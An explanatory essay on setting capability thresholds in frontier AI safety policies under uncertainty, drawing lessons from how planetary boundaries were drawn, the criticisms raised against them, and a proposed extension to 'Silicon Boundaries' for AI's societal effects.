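# Setting capability thresholds in frontier AI safety policies when the true limits are unknown

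## What a capability threshold is and what has to be known to set one

In a frontier safety policy, a developer of the most advanced AI models states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Most of these policies are based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A typical threshold is the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. Others concern cyberattacks or the ability to do the work of AI researchers.

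Nobody knows at what level of capability serious harm becomes likely, and the tests that measure where a model is relative to a threshold are rough. Environmental scientists and fisheries managers have set limits under similar uncertainty for decades.

### If a model can do X

The policies are conditional promises that if a model can do X, the developer will put safeguard Y in place before going further. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (Pistillo, 2025) splits the promise into two parts. First, the company names in advance the capabilities that would make further development or release too dangerous without extra protection. Second, if a model reaches one of those capabilities, the company adds the protection, and pauses further scaling and deployment if the protection looks insufficient.

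OpenAI sets two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical", for each kind of danger, according to the policy text in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

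The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the developers' industry body, gives two practical reasons to set the level beforehand. Protection against biological and cyber risks takes money and lead time, so a developer needs warning. Safety decisions also tend to become ad hoc without a threshold set in advance.

METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. Four more companies joined later, and seventeen Chinese developers made comparable voluntary commitments.

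METR had counted twelve published policies by December 2025. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also gives "at least 12", more than double the number a year earlier. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, all except those of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA. Eight policies included conditions for halting development, and seven included a commitment to bring out a model's full abilities during testing. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed no safety framework for six of the Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

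California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the National Law Review. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. In the European Union, signatories of the code of practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. Neither the California law nor the EU code specifies where the thresholds should lie. Developers in California must have thresholds, but they choose the levels themselves and can revise them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, the latest in effect since July 2026.

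### Compute, capability and risk

A limit could be based on a quantity other than capability. The EU's AI Act uses computing power, or compute. It places a general-purpose model in the class of "systemic risk" if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that developers can measure compute easily and forecast it early in development. But compute is a poor guide to danger, because better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of it. A compute threshold can therefore miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. Both Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum would use compute only as a first filter.

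A risk threshold directly specifies how much harm, at what probability, is too much. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues imagine a similar rule that a model must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. Aviation regulators have crash records and failure modes that engineers understand, but AI developers have very little of either, so their risk estimates are unreliable.

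A capability threshold lies between a count of arithmetic operations and the harm itself. A model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology, for example, if it can give a novice meaningful help, compared with the tools available in 2021, that enables the novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. A developer can test for something like this, but it is still a proxy for harm, because the same ability may be more or less dangerous depending on who has access and what defences exist. Meta tries to stay closer to the harm by starting from catastrophic outcomes and asking whether a model would uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one.

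Koessler and colleagues recommend using the types together. A company should first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would push risk past that point, and base its decisions mainly on those capabilities. Companies have mostly set their capability thresholds without first settling how much risk is too much. METR acknowledged in a footnote to the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there is no consensus on what counts as an "acceptable level" of risk. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of five leading developers still sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) is an attempt to start from expected harm instead.

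### From a feared harm to a test score

A capability threshold is based on a chain of inferences. Someone setting one identifies a harm, judges that a certain capability would be enough to cause it, picks a test to stand in for that capability, and chooses the test score that triggers action. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) contains enough detail to follow nearly all of this chain for cyberattacks.

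The fear is that AI will make high-impact cyberattacks cheaper. Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past fifteen years, including ransomware, state espionage and computer worms. It split each attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the final action on the target. One or two experts per attack estimated what each phase had cost, and the company estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate. This is a reasonable start, but one or two experts per attack is a small sample, future attacks may not resemble past ones, and there is no known way to calculate how many more attacks, or how much more damage, a given fall in cost would cause.

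Harm is also easier to estimate for cyber because there is a history to study. Google DeepMind calls its harm estimates for biological and similar weapons "highly uncertain" because historical and empirical data are lacking. For AI that speeds up AI research, it did not try to quantify the harm. It set those levels "in a holistic sense", where its research suggested a meaningful need for stronger protection.

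A model reaches Google DeepMind's first cyber level, to paraphrase slightly, if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". This definition is nearly circular, because a model has the dangerous capability if it is capable enough to be dangerous. The threshold can hardly be in the wrong place, but only because the definition leaves open how much help is enough. Pistillo collects similar complaints about other policies. For instance, observers could reasonably differ over what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first framework. Even a sharper definition would become outdated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that new vulnerabilities keep emerging while defenders patch existing ones, so the point of extreme risk moves.

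Testers measure this capability indirectly, with a set of hacking challenges at the level of an experienced security professional. They don't know whether a model that solves these challenges would also save a real attacker money against a real target. They also don't know whether they have seen the model at its best. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, through steps such as giving it tools, more computing time and software that lets it work in many steps. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than the company's own assessors do.

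Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the older version of the test, but in the newer version it solved none of 13 from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold, an early warning line, but not the capability threshold. It kept its safeguards in place as a precaution.

These two results put only loose bounds on the model's ability, because one set of challenges is nearly too easy for it and the other is too hard. The small number of challenges also adds measurement noise, which is variation in a score unrelated to the model's real ability. If the 13 new challenges were a random draw from a large stock of similar ones, a model that could solve a fifth of the stock would still have a 5.5% chance (0.8¹³) of scoring zero. The challenges are not a random draw, so the true uncertainty is harder to quantify and probably larger.

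### Acting too early and acting too late

A developer who uses such a chain can act too early, delaying or restricting a model that would have done no serious harm, or too late, releasing a dangerous model without the protection it needed. The first error is a false positive and the second is a false negative. *Trust but Verify* describes lawmakers as facing the same "evidence dilemma", in which a premature response may entrench ineffective policies and a delayed one may leave society exposed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which discusses thresholds for deciding whom to audit, adds that stakeholders will differ in their tolerance for false positives and false negatives.

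For a given test, moving the line makes one error rarer and the other more common. Where to put it therefore depends on what each error costs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) works this out for the decision to release a model after tests that found nothing wrong. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay, and let O₀ be the odds, before testing, that the model is unsafe. Release is the better choice only if the odds after testing are no higher than 1/L. To get there, the test result has to shrink the odds by a factor of at least L × O₀; equivalently, it must multiply them by no more than

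τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

For a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds, τ is 1/100, so a clean result must be a hundred times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If the harmful behaviour would show up in one trial out of a hundred, the regulator needs at least 915 trials. At one in a thousand, the number rises to 9,204, and at one in ten thousand to 92,097, which is beyond existing practice. The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to set, because someone has to choose L and nobody knows the harm rate for a rare catastrophe.

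Precaution means acting against a serious possible harm before there is proof that it will occur. In its weak form, which the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment made famous, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay protective measures. This permits early action but doesn't specify how early. In its strong form, precaution shifts the burden of proof to the developer, and the model counts as dangerous until the developer shows that it is safe. Because no finite number of tests can exclude every harm, the strong form needs a standard of proof to be usable, and a developer who sets a low standard can meet it easily.

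*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) describes the precautionary principle as binding on administration in EU law, and considers it compatible with starting from light tests and moving to more demanding ones if the results are inconclusive. Company practice mixes the weak and strong forms of the principle. Google DeepMind applies the weak form when it keeps safeguards on a model that has not reached a threshold. It is closer to the strong form when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold and, under its own rule, applies safeguards as if the model had. A test used for this purpose is called a rule-out test, because a poor result is supposed to show that the model is below the threshold. The company still judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

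### Where the limit is and where the model is

Two unknowns in the chain from harm to score are easy to confuse. The first is the true limit, the point at which harm becomes likely, if there is such a point. The second is how capable the model really is, as opposed to how it scored. More test questions, repeated runs and better elicitation reduce uncertainty about the model's capability, but not about the limit. Learning about the limit requires studies of past attacks, records of incidents, or experiments on what people can do with a model's help. Google DeepMind drew on one such experiment, a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work.

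A safety buffer, the distance deliberately left between the line that triggers action and the estimated true limit, has to cover both. Suppose that one could put the limit and the model on a single scale, and that the errors in placing them were independent and followed the normal bell curve, with standard deviations σ_limit and σ_model. Suppose also that the developer accepts a 5% chance that a model scoring exactly at the line has already passed the true limit. The buffer must then be

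1.645 × √(σ_limit² + σ_model²).

Suppose the uncertainty about the limit is 3 units and the error in testing the model is 1 unit. The buffer is then 5.2 units. Halving the test error reduces it only to 5.0, while halving the uncertainty about the limit reduces it to 3.0. So if the limit is the larger unknown, which seems likely for most AI risks, a much better test lets a developer shrink the buffer only slightly.

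In practice, poor elicitation can also make a model look weaker than it is, and a developer cannot average that error away by repeating the same test. The buffer also has to allow for progress between rounds of testing. For most AI harms, there is no common scale for expressing σ_limit.

Even within one company, the main uncertainty can shift from what a model can do to where the danger begins. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an earlier Google model, met the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind could not at first rule out that the model had also reached the capability threshold itself, but concluded after further analysis that it had not. The company then changed its view of where the danger begins and revised its framework to track real-world harm more closely. Under the revised framework, Gemini 3 Pro did not meet the alert threshold, even though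 it did significantly better than Deep Think on one biology benchmark and showed no significant change on a test of virology troubleshooting.

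## Planetary boundaries: how they were drawn and what critics objected to

A planetary boundary is a proposed limit on how far human activity may change one of the processes that keep the Earth's environment stable, such as the climate or the nitrogen cycle. A large group of scientists led by Johan Rockström of the Stockholm Resilience Centre proposed nine of them in *Planetary Boundaries* (Rockström, Steffen and colleagues, 2009). They looked for limits that would keep the planet close to its state in the Holocene, the unusually steady period of about 10,000 years in which people took up farming and built cities.

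"A safe operating space for humanity" (2009) published numbers for seven of the nine planetary boundaries, although the researchers did not know where most of the true limits lie and had no evidence of a global limit for several of the processes. The paper called these numbers "rough, first estimates only".

Will Steffen and colleagues revised the boundaries in 2015, and Katherine Richardson and colleagues did so again in 2023, in *Earth beyond Six of Nine Planetary Boundaries*. Since 2024 the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research has issued a yearly update, the Planetary Health Check. The 2009 paper estimated that humanity had crossed three boundaries. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's short history of the framework, *Planetary Boundaries*, gives four for 2015, six for 2023 and seven for 2025. Sangomla (2026) reported in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening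 trends* that the count was still seven in September 2026, with four of those in the high-risk zone.

### From a process to a line

Rockström and colleagues first chose processes in which human activity could cause unacceptable change on a continental or global scale, and in which decisions taken now could still affect the outcome.

For each process, they then chose a control variable, the measurable quantity on which to set the limit. It had to apply across the whole process, reliably track changes in it, and have usable data. They chose pragmatically, so the phosphorus variable measures a human pressure (how much phosphorus washes into the sea), while the biodiversity variable measures the final damage (how fast species die out).

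The third step was to estimate a zone of uncertainty. Rockström and colleagues distinguished a threshold, which is a true limit in nature regardless of what anyone prefers, from a boundary, which people choose. Because nobody can place a threshold exactly, they gave a range and put the boundary at its cautious end.

The distance from the boundary to the middle of the zone works as a safety buffer. Fisheries managers calculate such buffers from an estimated error and a stated probability of overshooting. Rockström and colleagues attached no probability to either end of their zones, so readers cannot tell how cautious the boundaries are.

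The position of each boundary also assumes that humanity has crossed none of the others, but by the paper's own count, three had already been crossed when it was published. Crossing one boundary can bring the limit for another process closer, so the published boundaries are probably less cautious than they look.

Later editions treat the upper end of the zone as a second line. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025) calls the range between the two lines the zone of increasing risk, and everything past the upper one the high-risk zone, where severe and irreversible damage is a strong possibility. Richardson has compared a boundary to a blood pressure limit. A patient above it won't necessarily have a heart attack, but the risk is higher and a doctor would want to bring the reading down.

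### The climate boundary in parts per million

The boundary for carbon dioxide in the air is 350 parts per million (ppm), compared with about 280 ppm before the industrial era. The concentration passed 350 ppm about two decades before 2009, and by 2009 it was about 387 ppm, so the boundary never served as an advance warning.

The carbon dioxide boundary comes mainly from the history of ice. Over the past 65 million years, the planet seems to have been largely free of ice until carbon dioxide fell to about 450 ppm, give or take 100. Rockström and colleagues inferred that raising the concentration back into the range of 350 to 550 ppm could eventually destroy some of the large polar ice sheets. The zone of uncertainty is therefore just the error bar on one estimate. They acknowledged that ice sheets may melt at a different concentration from the one at which they formed, which weakens the inference.

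They also worried that standard climate models left out slow feedbacks, such as shrinking ice sheets and shifting vegetation. The models gave about 3 °C of eventual warming for each doubling of carbon dioxide, and an estimate that included the slow feedbacks gave about 6 °C. If S is the warming per doubling and C the concentration, the eventual warming is

ΔT = S × log₂(C / 280).

At 350 ppm, the warming is 1.0 °C with the fast feedbacks alone and 1.9 °C with the slow ones included. At 550 ppm, it is 2.9 °C or 5.8 °C. So under the more pessimistic assumption, which includes the slow feedbacks, staying below 2 °C in the very long run requires holding CO₂ to roughly 350 ppm.

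Steffen and colleagues kept the boundary at 350 ppm in 2015 but cut the upper end of the zone from 550 to 450. They cited effects already visible at just under 400 ppm, including more frequent and longer heat waves and faster loss of ice from Greenland and Antarctica. The narrower zone makes the same concentration look more alarming. Globaïa's *A Living Planet* (2026), an online companion to the Health Check, gives a current concentration of 426 ppm, which is 38% of the way through the old zone and 76% of the way through the new one.

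Climate change has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which measures how much extra heat the atmosphere retains per square metre. Its boundary is +1 watt, and the upper end of its zone is +1.5. Globaïa puts the current value at 3.1, so climate change is in the high-risk zone by forcing, but not yet by carbon dioxide.

Part of this gap comes from gases other than carbon dioxide, but the two scales never matched well at the upper end. A common approximation for the forcing from carbon dioxide alone is 5.35 × ln(C / 280). It gives 1.2 watts at 350 ppm, close to the boundary of 1, but 2.5 watts at 450 ppm, well past the supposed equivalent of 1.5. Rockström and colleagues explained that the two boundary values matched only because cooling from airborne particles happened to cancel the warming from the other gases, and they warned that this could change.

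### Lines with no known tipping point behind them

The climate boundary is at least based on an estimate of where a tipping point lies. For land use, fresh water, nitrogen and biodiversity, Rockström and colleagues had no evidence of a global tipping point. They treated these as slow variables, which reduce the planet's ability to absorb shocks and so make a tipping point elsewhere more likely.

Nitrogen is the clearest example. Factories, crops, engines and fires convert about 150 million tonnes of nitrogen from the air each year into forms that living things can use, more than all natural processes on land. Much of it ends up in rivers and coastal waters. Rockström and colleagues proposed a limit of 35 million tonnes on the industrial and agricultural part, which they described as "a first guess only". They had no estimate for nitrogen comparable to the 450 ± 100 ppm of carbon dioxide from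 the ice record. Steffen and colleagues later raised the boundary to 62 million tonnes, a figure they took from a study of how much nitrogen would over-fertilise lakes and rivers.

Sometimes the revisers replaced the control variable altogether, as these examples show:

| Process | Boundary in 2009 (zone of uncertainty), from Rockström and colleagues | Boundary in 2025 (high-risk line), from Sakschewski and colleagues | Reading in 2025 |
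|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 350 ppm CO₂ (350–550) | 350 ppm CO₂ (450) | 423 ppm |
| Biodiversity | 10 extinctions per million species a year (10–100) | 10 (100) | 100–1,000 |
| Land | At most 15% of ice-free land under crops (15–20%) | At least 75% of original forest left (54%) | 59% |
| Fresh water | 4,000 km³ consumed a year (4,000–6,000) | River flow disturbed on at most 12.9% of land (50%) | 22.6% |
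| Phosphorus | Flow into the sea at most 10 times the natural rate (10–100) | 6.2 million tonnes a year spread on cropland (11.2) | 18.2 million tonnes |
| Ocean acidity | Aragonite saturation at least 80% of the pre-industrial level (70–80%) | Aragonite saturation of at least 2.86 (2.75) | 2.84 |

Land, fresh water and phosphorus were inside their boundaries in 2009 and are outside them now. Damage grew in between, but much of the change comes from redrawing the boundaries. Ocean acidity, the seventh boundary to be crossed, is a close call that also depends on where the line is drawn. It is measured by the saturation of aragonite, a mineral that corals and many shellfish build their skeletons and shells from, and lower saturation makes this harder. The 2009 paper set the boundary at 80% of the pre-industrial level, which it took to be 3.44, giving a limit of 2.75. A reading of 2.84 is within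 the 2009 boundary but outside the 2025 one.

Globaïa's *Planetary Boundaries*, a dashboard of the readings since 1950, warns that each edition applies its own definitions, so a reading can change even when the planet has not. Provisional limits should be revised as knowledge improves, but the revisions make the running count of crossed boundaries a poor measure of how fast the planet's condition is worsening.

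### Objection 1: there may be no threshold

In *Does the Terrestrial Biosphere Have Planetary Tipping Points?* (2013), Barry Brook and colleagues identified two ways the world's land ecosystems could tip together. Pressures could be similar everywhere and ecosystems could respond to them in similar ways, or the continents could be linked closely enough for a collapse on one to spread to the others. They thought neither was likely. Land clearing, for instance, varies enormously from place to place, and forests on different continents have only weak ecological ties to each other.

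Brook and colleagues accept that a single lake or forest can change abruptly. But if a thousand lakes each turn murky at a different level of pollution, the number of murky lakes rises smoothly as pollution increases, and no point on the global curve stands out as the place for a boundary.

Helmut Hillebrand and colleagues looked for thresholds in *Thresholds for Ecological Responses to Global Change Do Not Emerge from Empirical Data* (2020), which pooled 36 meta-analyses containing more than 4,600 measured effects of environmental change on natural communities of plants, animals and microbes. If thresholds were common, weak pressures should mostly produce small effects, and beyond some level of pressure the effects should become disproportionately larger and more variable. The researchers rarely found that pattern, either within single meta-analyses or across them. Effects mostly grew gradually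 with pressure, and even weak pressure sometimes did considerable harm.

They also ran simulations in which they built a threshold into artificial data and tried to recover it. A modest amount of natural variation was enough to hide it. The main result, the failure to find thresholds, is therefore weak evidence that there are none. It is much better evidence for Hillebrand and colleagues' practical conclusion that people who manage ecosystems can't count on finding a threshold in time to stop short of it.

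The objection is strongest for land, water and biodiversity. Neither paper does much to weaken the case for the climate boundary. Carbon dioxide mixes through the whole atmosphere, so the pressure is similar everywhere, and an ice sheet is a single connected object.

Defenders of the framework reply that a boundary does not need a threshold. The 2009 paper already rated a global threshold for land use as unlikely. *Planetary Boundaries*, an FAQ page from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a boundary as the point where risk rises above a safe level, and says that risk may rise smoothly, without a threshold.

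This reply works, but if risk rises smoothly, there is no natural point at which to set the boundary, so somebody has to decide how much risk is too much.

Some newer boundaries are based instead on the range of past conditions. In November 2026 a group including Rockström proposed limits for the frozen parts of the Earth, setting them near the edge of the range estimated for the Holocene. For sea ice, the proposed minimum is 19.8 million square kilometres, the 5th percentile of that range, and the extent in 2024 was 16.5 million. Such a rule is clear and repeatable, and it does not depend on a tipping point. However, it marks where familiar conditions end, which may be well before serious harm begins.

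### Objection 2: the control variable may be a poor proxy

The biodiversity boundary allows ten extinctions a year for every million species. For the roughly 10,000 species of birds, that would be one extinction every ten years. The usual rate in the fossil record is between 0.1 and 1 extinctions a year per million species, and Rockström and colleagues put the boundary within a factor of ten of this background rate. They estimated the present rate at 100 or more.

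They acknowledged that the measure was weak. They wanted to capture how living things regulate the rest of the planet, for example by storing carbon and recycling water, but judged that science had no single measure of that, so they offered the extinction rate as an "interim indicator". They also pointed out that losing a top predator or a reef-building coral can transform an ecosystem, while losing some other species may change little.

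José Montoya, Ian Donohue and Stuart Pimm attacked this boundary as implausible science and pernicious policy in *Planetary Boundaries for Biodiversity* (2018). They saw no evidence that how ecosystems function changes in a particular way at ten extinctions per million species, or at any other global rate. A species contributes to an ecosystem where it lives and in proportion to its numbers. It can disappear from most of its range, and stop contributing to the ecosystems there, long before it goes extinct and counts toward the global rate.

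Rockström, Richardson, Steffen and Georgina Mace replied in the same journal that their critics had confused a boundary with a tipping point. They had placed the line on grounds of precaution and had not claimed that the biosphere collapses there. The 2015 revision had also split the boundary in two, with the extinction rate standing only for genetic diversity and a separate measure standing for how well ecosystems function. Montoya and colleagues were not satisfied, and called their rejoinder *Why a Planetary Boundary, If It Is Not Planetary, and the Boundary Is Undefined?*

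The critics seem to have the better case on the narrow question of the proxy. The reply explains why a cautious line may be reasonable without a tipping point, but it doesn't show that the extinction rate tracks what the boundary is supposed to protect.

Finding a better measure has been difficult. In 2015 Steffen and colleagues used an index of how intact a region's wild populations are, with the boundary at 90% and a zone of uncertainty down to 30%. The 2023 revision replaced this index with the amount of plant growth that people harvest or prevent, as a percentage of total pre-industrial growth. The boundary is now 10% and the high-risk line is 20%.

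Sakschewski and colleagues put the actual share at 30% in 2025, and Globaïa gives 21% for 2026. People can't have cut what they take from nature by almost a third in a year, so the drop must come mostly from a change in data or method. The drop is 9 percentage points, and the zone between the boundary and the high-risk line is only 10 points wide. Because this variable is so hard to measure, an estimate can move by most of the zone's width even when the actual share hasn't changed.

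### Objection 3: local damage does not add up to a global limit

In 2012, Ted Nordhaus, Michael Shellenberger and Linus Blomqvist of the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation that favours technological solutions to environmental problems, published *The Planetary Boundaries Hypothesis*. They argued that six of the ten limits (counting nitrogen and phosphorus separately) have no global tipping point of their own: land use, biodiversity, nitrogen, fresh water, airborne particles and chemical pollution. Their effects are mainly local and regional.

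The 2009 boundary for fresh water limits global consumption to 4,000 cubic kilometres a year, but the world can stay well under that total while particular rivers run dry. If a farmer drains a river in a dry region, saving the same volume of water in Norway does nothing for the people and wildlife downstream. Rockström and colleagues estimated global consumption at 2,600 cubic kilometres a year, well within the limit, and reported in the same passage that a quarter of the world's river basins run dry before reaching the sea.

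Nordhaus and colleagues also objected that a global cap leaves out the benefits of crossing it. Nitrogen fertiliser feeds a large part of humanity. Some fields get so much that the excess pollutes the water, while others, especially in parts of Africa, get too little for a decent harvest. A single worldwide total doesn't show this difference, and a uniform cut would hurt the places that need more.

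Rockström and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They separated processes that act on the whole planet from the top down, such as climate change, from those in which local damage builds from the bottom up. They said bottom-up damage could become a global concern if the same collapse happened in many places at once, or if local changes together pushed a global process towards its own limit. Clearing forests, for example, releases carbon and reduces rainfall downwind.

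The revisions also partly met the objection. The forest boundary now differs by type of forest, at 85% of the original area for tropical and boreal forests and 50% for temperate ones, which have less influence on the global climate. For water, Sakschewski and colleagues measure the share of land where people have disturbed river flow beyond its natural variation, so water saved in Norway no longer offsets a dried-up river elsewhere. This is an improvement, but it concedes much of the objection, because the new variable adds up local damage instead of limiting the use of a global stock of water.

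A global boundary can also be too lenient for some regions. The variable for airborne particles is the difference in haziness between the northern and southern hemispheres, because a large difference can shift the monsoon rains. The difference is currently 0.06 and the boundary is 0.10, so this process counts as safe. Yet Sangomla reports that particle pollution in South Asia has passed regional limits, which the global measure does not show.

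### Objection 4: a line can license damage up to it

In *Thresholds Risk Prolonged Degradation*, a 2009 comment published alongside the original proposal, the biogeochemist William Schlesinger argued that managing the environment by thresholds can let people continue slow, widespread damage until they reach a threshold. By the time they get near it, the habits that caused the damage may be too hard to change.

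Some of the wording in the 2009 paper supports him. Crops covered about 12% of the ice-free land, and the boundary was 15%. Rockström and colleagues wrote of "the allowed 3 % expansion", about 400 million hectares, an area larger than India. They expected farmers to use it up within decades. The places they suggested for expansion included abandoned farmland in Europe and North America, but also parts of the savannas of Africa and South America.

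Phosphorus is a more worrying case. Rockström and colleagues wanted to avoid a collapse of oxygen in the deep ocean, which may explain some past mass extinctions. Modelling suggested that a sustained flow 20% above the natural rate could have been enough to start such events. They nevertheless set the boundary at ten times the natural rate, slightly above the actual flow of eight to nine times. They reasoned that the process takes thousands of years, and that reserves of phosphate rock would probably run out first. In their model, ten times the natural flow for a thousand years would raise the oxygen-starved share of the ocean from 14% to 22%.

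That may be a reasonable way to avoid a global catastrophe, but phosphorus ruins lakes at far lower levels. A policymaker who looked only at the boundary would have concluded that no reduction was necessary. Schlesinger singled out the phosphorus limit as too generous. Stephen Carpenter and Elena Bennett reached a similar conclusion in 2011, when they calculated a boundary based on the health of fresh water and found that humanity had already far exceeded it.

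The usual defence of a boundary is that it sits at the cautious end of the zone of uncertainty, so damage below it should be tolerable. This holds only if the control variable captures the damage that matters, and in 2009 the variable for phosphorus captured the slowest and most remote kind. Later revisions removed the room that the early boundaries left for cropland and phosphorus, which suggests that the revisers took the problem seriously. But Schlesinger's objection is about how people behave once they have a limit, and the wording of a scientific paper is only weak evidence about that.

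For "novel entities", meaning synthetic chemicals, plastics and similar inventions, the variable is the share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety testing, and the current boundary is zero. This is the strong form of precaution, since nobody can treat the boundary as permission for some untested releases. However, the variable measures only whether testing took place, so it can't show how much harm the chemicals do.

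### Objection 5: the acceptable risk is a value judgement

Frank Biermann and Rakhyun Kim reviewed a decade of debate in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework* (2020). They stressed that a "safe" limit depends on how much risk is acceptable and to whom. Scientists can estimate the effects of 350 or 450 ppm of carbon dioxide, but choosing between them requires a judgment about what is tolerable, and people on a low island may judge differently from people still waiting for reliable electricity. A small group of experts, mostly from rich countries, had in effect made that judgment for everyone.

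The phrase "planetary boundaries" appeared in drafts for the 2012 United Nations conference on sustainable development but not in the final declaration. Some poorer countries feared that such limits would make economic development and poverty reduction lower priorities.

Rockström and colleagues listed their value judgements in a box in the original paper. These concerned what counts as unacceptable change, how close to the danger people are willing to go, and how far ahead they should look. They wrote that the position of a boundary depends on the risk "the global community is willing to take". They had no way to ask the global community, so they used their own judgement and chose the cautious end.

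It is unclear how much risk that choice implies, even for the climate boundary. Suppose the error in the estimate of 450 ± 100 ppm for the ice sheets follows a bell curve. If "± 100" means one standard deviation, there is a 16% chance that the true limit is below 350 ppm. If it means a 95% range, the chance is 2.5%. Someone who read it as one standard deviation and wanted only a 5% chance that the true limit is below the boundary would have to set the boundary at 450 − 1.645 × 100 = 286 ppm, almost the pre-industrial level. The same evidence therefore supports quite different boundaries depending on how much risk is acceptable, and the paper never gives a number for that.

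That choice has large practical effects. Carbon dioxide is rising by roughly 3 ppm a year, so the 100 ppm between the boundary and the middle of the original zone equals more than thirty years of emissions at today's pace.

The public presentation has been less careful than the original paper. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Planetary Health Check* site describes the boundaries as "scientifically defined guardrails", which leaves out that where they are set depends on someone's tolerance for risk. The institute's question-and-answer page is better, because it explains that the authors chose the lower end of the range on the precautionary principle.

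A related project, the Earth Commission, has responded by making the values explicit. In 2023 it published "safe and just" limits, which are based on avoiding significant harm to people, such as lost lives, displacement and hunger, as well as on keeping the planet stable. This makes the values easier to debate but leaves open who should settle the debate, which is the harder part of Biermann and Kim's objection.

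### The same framework applied to AI's effects on society

In March 2026 two specialists in sustainable finance, Jakob Thomä of Theia Finance Labs and Ben Caldecott, director of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, applied the framework to AI. *Silicon Boundaries* (Thomä and Caldecott, 2026) defines a Silicon Boundary as a threshold at which AI and similar technologies destabilise society by more than their benefits make up for. It covers everything that runs on large amounts of computing power, including social media, screens and robots as well as AI models.

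They propose nine categories, the same number as the planetary boundaries. These range from shared information and social cohesion to health, security, financial stability and the environment. Within these they list more than thirty individual boundaries, drawn from a literature review, workshops and interviews. No boundary has a number yet, because definitions and thresholds are still "under preparation". A diagram comparing carbon with silicon shows warming on the carbon side, with a limit of 1.5 °C. The silicon side lists screen time, the spread of digital services and computing power as possible measures, with question marks in place of the limit.

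Thomä and Caldecott have carried out only part of the 2009 method. They have chosen the processes and suggested a few control variables, but they have not estimated any zones of uncertainty. They also define a Silicon Boundary as the point at which things have already gone wrong on balance, which leaves out the cautious buffer that separates a boundary from a threshold.

Even that point is ambiguous. The Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *Silicon Boundaries*, a page about the research programme, describes it both as where AI "begins to erode" something society needs and as where costs start to outweigh benefits. These two points can be far apart. Suppose that using x units of a technology brings benefits of 10x and costs of x². Some erosion begins with the first unit. Beyond x = 5, each further unit adds more costs than benefits. Total costs equal total benefits only at x = 10, where society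 is no better off than if it had never adopted the technology.

The proposal inherits all five objections, though not to the same degree.

Objection 1 applies more strongly to Thomä and Caldecott's boundaries than to the climate. They are right that unsettled science does not mean the boundaries don't exist, but this is not evidence that they do. One of their main examples is loneliness, which they say raises the risk of death by 26%. This harm grows with the number of lonely people, and the figure is not evidence of a level at which society tips. They do expect tipping points, and say they are still analysing them in several categories.

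The report's proxies, the subject of objection 2, are weak. Thomä and Caldecott acknowledge that the harm depends on how much computing power people use, what they use it for and how society responds. The same amount could run a hospital's diagnostic software or a disinformation campaign. Thomä and Caldecott also suggest that it may make sense to limit computing for personal consumption while expanding it for uses such as healthcare, which a boundary on total computing could not do.

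On objection 3, the Oxford group itself says that the boundaries "are not the same in every society". A country with trusted institutions may cope with a wave of fake videos that would wreck an election elsewhere, so it is hard to see what a single global number would mean. The objection is weaker for listed risks that cross borders easily, such as cyberattacks and financial crashes.

Objection 4, that a limit can turn into a licence, applies unusually directly here. Thomä and Caldecott borrow the idea of a carbon budget and picture an amount of computing "consistent with silicon boundaries", beyond which the industry's planned expansion is at risk of becoming worthless. An investor could read such a budget as an amount to be used in full. A newer version of the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group page gives the programme's aim as understanding "how much AI society can productively absorb" and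 raising that amount over time.

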